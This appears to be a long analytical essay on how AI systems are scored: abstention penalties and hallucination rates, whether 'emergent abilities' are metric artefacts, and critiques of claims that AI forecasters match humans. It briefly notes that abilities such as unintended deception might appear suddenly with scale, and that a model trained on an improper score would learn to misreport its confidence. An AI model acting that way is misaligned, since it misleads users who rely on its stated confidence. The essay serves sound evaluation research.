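Some evaluators deliberately leave the penalty unstated. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that search a set of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, which implies a threshold of 80%, but doesn't disclose the penalty, in order to measure how the products behave as shipped. This is reasonable for a buyer, since ordinary users don't state a penalty when they ask a question. Stating the penalty is better for comparing what models can do, because it doesn't favour models whose default caution happens to suit that penalty.

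In either case, someone has to decide what counts as an abstention. For one model in Moon's study, a language model grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

### Scoring probabilities instead of decisions

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty treats all answers above the threshold alike. He adds "I don't know" to the list of options and scores the probabilities the model gives to the whole list. In its basic form, the *Distributional Correctness Score* (DCS) is

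DCS = (probability of the right option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0. In Burns's main example, option C is correct:

| A | B | C | D | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.12 |

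Accuracy counts both models as right, but the second put much of its remaining probability on abstaining rather than on wrong answers. An evaluator can multiply the wrong options' probability by L to get the same thresholds as before.

Burns tested six small models on twelve benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. Burns interprets the negative scores as a significant tendency to make things up, but they can also come from uncertainty. If a model gives almost no probability to "I don't know", its score is about 2 × (probability of the right option) − 1, which is negative whenever that probability is below 50%. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.5.

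The DCS is also not a proper score, as Burns acknowledges. Suppose one of two options has a 60% chance of being right. A model's expected score is 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%, but 0.20 if it reports 100% for the more likely option. In general, the best strategy is to put 100% on the most likely option if its chance is above 50%, and 100% on "I don't know" otherwise. A model trained to maximise the DCS would therefore learn not to report the differences in confidence that the score was meant to capture.

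Burns replies that factual questions have definite answers, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. But a user who acts on a model's confidence still needs that confidence to be calibrated.

In *ECUASₙ*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) keep the score proper without choosing a single penalty. They consider a system that gives one answer with a confidence q, and a user who accepts or rejects it. The loss is 0 for accepting a right answer, 1 for accepting a wrong one, and γ for rejecting either. The user should accept if the chance of error, 1 − q, is at most γ. In terms of the penalty L, γ is 1 / (1 + L).

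The researchers then average the user's cost over all relevant values of γ, giving each a weight proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. With n = 1, every rejection cost counts equally. For questions with an unlimited number of possible answers, the cost works out as

(1 − q)² if the answer is right

1 + q² if it is wrong

The average over a test is then the Brier score of the model's confidence plus its error rate. On yes/no questions, this average is four times the Brier score, so it ranks models A, B and C in the same order as before.

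The choice of n determines which users count most. Setting n = 0 gives more weight to low rejection costs, which belong to users who accept only answers that are very likely to be right. An error made with 99% confidence then receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.0 at n = 1. As n grows, the measure approaches the plain error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

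ECUAS suits a developer who doesn't know how much harm errors will do to users. But it needs a confidence value for every answer, and choosing n is still a judgement about whose harm counts. A simpler remedy is to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. From these, a reader can work out the score for any penalty, as in the SimpleQA table, although the result only describes how the model behaved under that test's instructions.

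### Accuracy and hallucination rate side by side

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks models on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, in three ways: by accuracy, by net score and by *hallucination rate*. Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

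In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. A different model leads each of its rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

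The published figures are enough to estimate the rest for two of these models:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or no answer | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score at L = 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable gives more correct answers, while Carbon makes far fewer errors. They score the same at a penalty of about 0.5, or a threshold of roughly 35%. Fable suits someone who can easily check an answer, such as a person looking for leads, and Carbon suits someone who will act on the answer without checking it. Neither accuracy nor the net score would show this on its own.

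The hallucination rate is no better than accuracy as a single measure, because a model that always abstains gets 0%. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard shortly before the October update, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%, while one with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of 25%, despite making four times as many errors.

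An earlier set of results shows that abstaining well and stating accurate confidence are different skills. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, but its stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was hardly better calibrated than if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

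## Accuracy curves and claims of sudden new abilities

Charts of AI progress often plot test accuracy against model size. If accuracy stays at the level of guessing for several sizes and then rises sharply, the largest models seem to have suddenly gained a new ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

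On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that a different type of model might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

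These results mattered for predicting risk because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too. Wei and colleagues gave unintended deception and harmful content as possible examples. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already pointed out that developers could predict a model's average loss but not its specific capabilities, which made the consequences of releasing it hard to anticipate.

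### Two ways a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the metric. A model may improve steadily while its score jumps, and this can happen in two ways.

Top-answer accuracy changes in a step, because a multiple-choice answer scores zero until the right option becomes more probable than every other option. Suppose six models of increasing size take a four-option test. The average probability of the right option rises by two percentage points from each model to the next, and the three wrong options share the rest equally. The right option is then the top answer whenever its probability is above 0.25. Its probability varies between questions, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02.

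| Model | Average probability of the right option | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1% | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.812 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 31% | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 69% | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 93% | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 99% | 0.654 |

Accuracy rises by 38 points between models 3 and 4, although the probability of the right option rises no more there than at any other step. The Brier score falls by about 0.04 at each step.

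Accuracy starts near zero here because the smallest model assigns slightly more probability to a wrong option than to the right one. Published curves usually start near the level of guessing. This could happen if a small model chose the same letter every time, which would be right on about a quarter of the questions. Accuracy would stay near that level until the model had learned enough to overcome its bias toward that letter.

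The other way is a product. If an answer is L tokens long and the test accepts only an exact match, every token must be right. With a probability p of getting each token right, and treating the tokens as independent,

accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

| Probability per token | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Average errors in 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
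| 0.6 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |

The number of errors falls steadily, but accuracy on the ten-token answers stays close to zero before rising quickly. A small test exaggerates this effect. A model with 0.1% accuracy would score exactly zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests, and would seem completely unable to do the task.

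*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes what may be a real example. Among the 19 models tested, those trained with less than a certain amount of compute scored almost zero on its reasoning test, and scores rose suddenly above that threshold. But the last step in one set of problems was a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for a large model. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

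### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. Performance improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to correct an answer.

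They also generated more test questions, enough to measure very low accuracies. Every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the product formula predicts. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which correctly predicted a result that the original charts could not show.

Next they examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of a jump. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, since the most frequently used metrics would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause.

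The researchers could avoid this problem with LaMDA because its outputs were public. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, switched to the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. Small image models became steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed limit.

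Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appeared to be mirages. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the researchers' own university, was bolder, telling readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence and quoting Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

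### Whether partial credit answers the claim

Wei and colleagues had considered whether the metric explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that log loss improved among small models even while accuracy stayed near the level of guessing. They still doubted that the metric was the whole explanation, partly because the jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. The step mechanism can explain those jumps, since it applies even to a single choice. Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit on three text-writing tasks, and the jumps remained. However, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can also change sharply when a model's error rate changes only a little.

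Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point about reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. It compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

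This reply is right about usefulness. If a task needs ten correct steps, a model that gets 35% of its answers right is far more useful, or more dangerous, than one that gets 0.1% right. But someone who had measured the probability of each step could have predicted the change.

Wei's other objection was that nobody had shown how to use the smooth scores of small models to predict when accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made much the same criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Wei also noted that on one task, transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, log loss itself had a large kink.

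Prediction has improved since then. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a 2025 project in which likelihood-based scores made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. DataDecide compares 25 collections of training text, so its results are probably more useful for choosing between them than for predicting when an ability will appear. In the 2024 study of option probabilities described earlier, also led by Schaeffer, switching to the Brier score recovered little of the lost predictability.

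### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Pretraining loss is a model's average log loss on its training text. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve English and Chinese datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

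On eight of the datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K maths problems), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using two continuous measures. The average probability of the right option had the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve before that threshold, but they argued that this early improvement didn't count.

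The argument uses two imaginary models whose answers don't depend on the question. One always gives 100% to option A, and the other always gives 25% to each of the four options. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the first has a Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore come entirely from a loss of false confidence. In Murphy's terms, the calibration error falls to zero while the resolution stays at zero. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the tested models reached the loss threshold.

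Wei and colleagues had seen a similar effect in LaMDA's log loss. As the models grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at the model size where accuracy rose sharply.

Du and colleagues applied the same argument to the LaMDA results that had seemed to remove the jumps. Those charts covered four tasks with two, two, four and five options. On one of them, even the smallest model had a Brier score of about 0.25, which seemed too low for the usual formula. They therefore suspected that the scores had been divided by the number of options, one of the versions of the Brier score described earlier. If so, uniform guessing would score as follows:

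| Options | Guessing, usual sum | Guessing, divided by the number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

By these baselines, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then show small models approaching the score for guessing and the largest one passing it. This reading is a plausible inference from the chart. Marking the score for guessing on the chart would have shown whether it is correct.

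Du and colleagues go too far, however, in treating every improvement above 0.75 as irrelevant to the task. A model that gives 97% to its top answer and 1% to each of the other three, and is right 40% of the time, has a Brier score of about 1.15. That is much worse than the 0.75 from uniform guessing, but the model clearly has some ability at the task, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. Their conclusion about MMLU and C-Eval is safer because accuracy and the probability of the right option were also flat.

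Their finding also differs from the most dramatic version of the 2022 claim, because performance climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Even so, a forecaster who saw only the flat part of the curve would not have known that performance would start to rise.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) offer a reason the flat part of an accuracy curve can be misleading. They scored 56 models by the squared gap between 1 and the probability assigned to the right option. By this measure, performance on a Persian question-answering task improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and an arithmetic task still rose sharply. When they grouped the questions by difficulty, they found that as models grew, performance at first fell on the hard questions and rose on the easy ones. The two trends roughly cancelled out, which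 kept the average flat.

One hard question was about which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer the lowest probability of the four options, and one of the two most probable options would have been right if the question had left out the word "doesn't".

Wu and Lo used these separate trends in models below the threshold to forecast the rise in accuracy, and their forecasts were better than those of a standard method. But they located the threshold by looking at the full accuracy curve, so their forecasts used data right up to the jump, and a developer might need a warning much earlier.

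### Repeated training runs

Most of these charts show only one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small models, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

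At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed. The most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of models that succeeded rose more gradually. A chart with one run per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

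The results still formed two clusters when the researchers also used a continuous measure, the highest log loss on any token of the right answer, so exact-match scoring did not create the clusters.

They found the same pattern on MMLU after resetting the final layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retraining 80 copies on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The copies formed two clusters, one with accuracy near zero and the other with accuracy of 25% or more. Log loss on MMLU also clustered, but loss on the training text did not. The split was mostly due to format, because the failing copies didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models can learn a skill in an all-or-nothing way than that they suddenly acquire knowledge of law or physics.

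Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within single training runs. They used open Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump usually came earlier in larger models.

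The researchers also tested what had changed inside the models. A model's *attention heads* determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they transferred the patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after the leap to one saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change, because the researchers measured the probability itself. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, and the leaps happened during training, not between model sizes.

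### What a smooth curve can hide

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. The evidence supports this. Scoring by accuracy created much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, and may have done the same in the Korean test. It does not explain the threshold on MMLU or the clusters in repeated training runs, both of which remain when continuous scores are used.

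A smooth average can also hide real jumps. Suppose a test has 100 questions and each larger model learns exactly one more of them, so that the probability of the right answer on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.95. The average probability would rise in a straight line, by only 0.007 at each size. That line would give no warning to someone worried about one dangerous skill, because it would not show which question the next model would learn. Stanford HAI's assurance that we would see general intelligence coming therefore needed more support than smooth curves on past tasks.

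## Accuracy figures in claims about AI forecasters

An AI forecaster estimates the probability of future events, such as a law passing by a given date. Researchers usually compare it with human forecasters, and the standard measure is the Brier score. However, in September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, supported its announcement of a "superhuman" forecaster with two accuracy figures less than one percentage point apart.

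### FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd

Phan, Zeng and colleagues introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024). The bot searches for news articles, lists reasons for and against an event, weighs them and gives a probability. The team tested it on 177 past events from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (± 1.4) and the crowd's was 87.0%.

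The gap is about 1.2 questions out of 177. It isn't a whole number because the bot's figure is an average. Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, quote the technical report as saying that the team sampled five forecasts per question and averaged all metrics across them. If the bot and the crowd had favoured opposite answers on ten questions, a gap of this size would mean the bot was right on five or six of them.

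The announcement doesn't explain the ± 1.4. With 177 questions, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the chance in which questions were chosen alone, so the ± 1.4 may only measure how much the five samples varied.

Phan and colleagues called their bot superhuman because it was level with a crowd of forecasters, not because of the 0.7 points. They argued that such crowds are mostly superhuman, since they do better than individuals. They added that they weren't claiming superiority in every respect, just as researchers call image classifiers superhuman on a particular test even though specially altered images can fool them. Press coverage left some of this out. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* reported that the bot had "surpassed the experts".

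The announcement doesn't define accuracy either. In the LessWrong discussion, also titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reader asked for a definition, and the only reply was another reader's guess that it was the average probability assigned to the outcomes that occurred. That score would be improper because it would reward a forecaster for claiming certainty.

The crowd's 87.0% seems more likely to be the share of its top answers that were right than the average probability it gave to the actual outcomes. It matches 154 right answers out of 177, and an unrelated percentage would match a whole number of right answers only about one time in six. The crowd's Brier score of 0.0952 also supports this reading. A calibrated forecaster gives the actual outcomes an average probability of 1 minus twice its expected Brier score, which is about 81% for a score of 0.0952. The top answers of a calibrated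 crowd with that score could be right anywhere from 81% to 89% of the time, a range that includes 87.0%.

The bot's position relative to the crowd depends on the measure, on one processing step and, above all, on the questions:

| Test | Questions | Bot | Crowd | Which was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 177 | 87.7% | 87.0% | Bot, by 0.7 points |
| Brier score, original probabilities | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | Crowd, by 0.0047 |
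| Brier score, adjusted probabilities | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | Bot, by 0.0018 |
| Brier score, retest by Danny Halawi | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 | Crowd, by 0.054 |

The adjustment in the third row is *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to correct new probabilities. The team applied it to the bot but not to the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted too. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges a conflict of interest, but the question is fair. Such an adjustment can easily leave accuracy unchanged, because it may not change any of the top answers.

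Accuracy also can't detect some inconsistent forecasts. A LessWrong reader asked FiveThirtyNine whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050. It answered 35%, 30% and 30%, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Because each probability is below 50%, accuracy scoring would record all three forecasts simply as "no".

Still, the Brier scores on the original 177 questions would have led readers to much the same conclusion as the accuracy figures, that the bot was roughly level with the crowd. The retest suggests a larger problem that using a different score could not have fixed.

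### Later information in the test

The team tested the bot on events that had already happened, a method called *backtesting* or retrodiction. This is quick, but it works only if the system has no access to information from after the forecast date. Phan and colleagues tried to ensure this by choosing events after GPT-4o's training data ended and limiting searches to articles published before a set date.

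Readers soon found possible leaks in both safeguards. One LessWrong reader searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of an example in the announcement, with a cut-off of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but someone had updated it in April 2024. Search rankings can leak information even without edits, because older articles that predicted an event may attract more readers and links after it happens, and then appear higher in the results.

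Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, questioned the other safeguard. The team had assumed that GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023. Halawi pointed out that the model knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House. That happened at the end of October and was the subject of a Metaculus question.

Halawi then ran the team's own code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023, and the last row of the table shows the result. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. The crowd improved on that by 0.109 and the bot by 0.055, about half as much.

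One reader thought the retest results were so bad that someone else should check the method before anyone trusted them. That caution is reasonable, since Halawi published the figures in a social media thread rather than a paper. The new questions were harder, but that is a weaker explanation for the bot's poor score than a flawed method, because the crowd's score worsened by much less on the same questions. Leaks in the search results are also a weaker explanation, because any that remained would probably have helped the bot.

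The retest can't show how much of the original result came from leakage, because it changed the questions as well as the dates. The team says its precautions were stricter than the critics assumed. The reader who found the updated article later confirmed that the code checks for tags showing when a page last changed, but doubted that such tags are reliable.

Careful backtesting may limit the problem. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models short summaries of news articles instead of the articles themselves. For 334 questions, Lu collected the news afterwards using a date filter. For another 130, Lu collected it on the day each question opened, which rules out later edits. The models did about equally well on both sets. The surest safeguard is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, and a member of the Metaculus team replied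 to the announcement by inviting the bot's developers to enter it in a live tournament.

### When a proper score also misleads

Halawi's earlier study, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used the Brier score as its main measure. Its system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149. In the abstract, the researchers wrote that their system "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters" and sometimes "surpasses" it.

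Saying that the system "nears" the crowd is generous, because it achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over a constant 50% forecast. FutureSearch also points out that the researchers called a difference of more than 0.02 a large margin when they compared language models with that constant forecast. The gap between their system and the crowd was 0.03.

"Surpasses" in the abstract refers to a test in which the system used a set of rules to choose when to forecast. Knowing when to forecast is useful, but a reader could easily take the sentence as a claim about the whole test. After a blog posted the title and abstract, one commenter wrote that it was "no surprise that LLMs can match us".

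Accuracy would have made the gap clearer here. The system's top answers were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the crowd's. On a test of about 900 questions, that is a gap of roughly fifty questions, whereas FiveThirtyNine's was about one. The misleading impression came from the summary, which was inconsistent with both metrics.

A second paper from 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* by Schoenegger and colleagues, had a different problem. The researchers took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference between this "crowd" and a human one. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so they also tested for *equivalence*, which requires choosing in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They set this margin at a Brier score difference of 0.081.

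That margin is wide. In FutureSearch's results, the human crowd scored 0.19, so any forecaster scoring up to 0.271 would count as its equal, including one who says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Someone who knows every answer in advance would also count as no better than someone who assigns a probability of 72% to each right answer.

The Brier score worked as intended here, but there were too few questions to support a precise conclusion. According to a calculation Lu cites, a noticeably worse forecaster would still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

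Lu's study illustrates a third way to misread a proper score, which is to compare scores from different sets of questions. The best of its twelve models, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Lu writes in the abstract that frontier models "ostensibly" surpass the human crowd, but the crowd's score of 0.149 came from Halawi and colleagues' study, which used different questions. The crowd in another study scored 0.121, which would make o3 look worse than the crowd. Lu warns that such scores are not directly comparable. The firmer finding is that the models did significantly worse than expert forecasters whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the same questions.

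### How ForecastBench scores forecasters

Backtests also go out of date. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, note that the questions in Halawi's study had all resolved by January 2024, and that newer models have training data from after that date. They therefore built ForecastBench, which is regularly updated with new questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it and compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

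Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites that show the crowd's current probability. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

Because forecasters answer different questions, FRI adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the adjustment for market questions uses the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question together with the skill of each forecaster. Since March 2026, FRI has published the results as a Brier Index:

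index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100, and Epoch AI describes 50 as the score for an uninformed guess.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, gives enough detail to reconstruct the market scores for 11 August 2026. The first row below is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. The second row is that difference plus the market's average Brier score over all market questions, 0.0769.

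| | Superforecasters | Cassi (leading AI system) | Copying the price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0220 | +0.0076 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0596 | 0.0549 | 0.0845 |
| Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 | 70.9 |

The last column matters because most entrants receive a market price with the question. Copying that price scores 70.9 without any forecasting. This differs slightly from the market's own score because the price in the prompt is ten days older than the one FRI uses for scoring.

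When FRI gave its own baseline models the same questions with and without the price, they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The models would have scored higher by repeating the price, but a reader who saw only the 68.1 might mistake them for competent forecasters. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying the price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. The article says these entries lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the newer price, so the 442 probably include some that did about as well as an entry that copied the shown price.

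### Claims of parity in 2026

In late 2025, superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend to parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, and that Cassi had become the first named system to rank above them on market questions. Superforecasters still had the highest overall index, 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a company blog post from the same month.

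"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that FRI could not rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity. FRI says in its caveats that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

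Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published several replies to such claims. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

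The human score on market questions is based on 57 resolved questions, while some AI systems have answered thousands, and the humans and AI systems had no questions in common. Dominus estimates the superforecasters' advantage over the market at between 0.002 and 0.035, and Cassi's at between 0.006 and 0.040. The difference of one index point between them is tiny compared with these ranges.

Some of Cassi's lead may well also be luck, because FRI singled it out for being at the top of the leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster in an FRI survey who warned that with enough evaluations, some AI system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Dominus argues that Cassi's result needs no correction for this because FRI had already singled it out, but FRI based that choice on the same leaderboard.

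Headlines have also cited the wrong leaderboard. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that only one was still above them by mid-April. On the main board, superforecasters then led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board by July.

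Good Judgment's summary of the April scores needs care too. It converted the two indices to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and described the AI's error as about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. Both Brier scores include the average market score, which rose by 37% between April and August as harder questions joined the pool. With August's average, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error about a third larger. The superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points over those months, although they made no new forecasts.

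Good Judgment also questions whether the top AI systems do their own forecasting or mostly follow market prices. FRI had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus replies that the superforecasters saw market prices too, and quotes one who thought a price of 36% was "about right". The objection is strongest for questions without a market, where neither humans nor AI would have a price to start from.

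### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares teams of bots with teams of paid expert forecasters on the same live questions, which avoids leakage and the need to adjust for difficulty. Its head-to-head score is based on the logarithmic score. On a yes/no question, it is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the bots did worse.

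*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for six seasons. The last column shows what each score would mean if every question were yes/no.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
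| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
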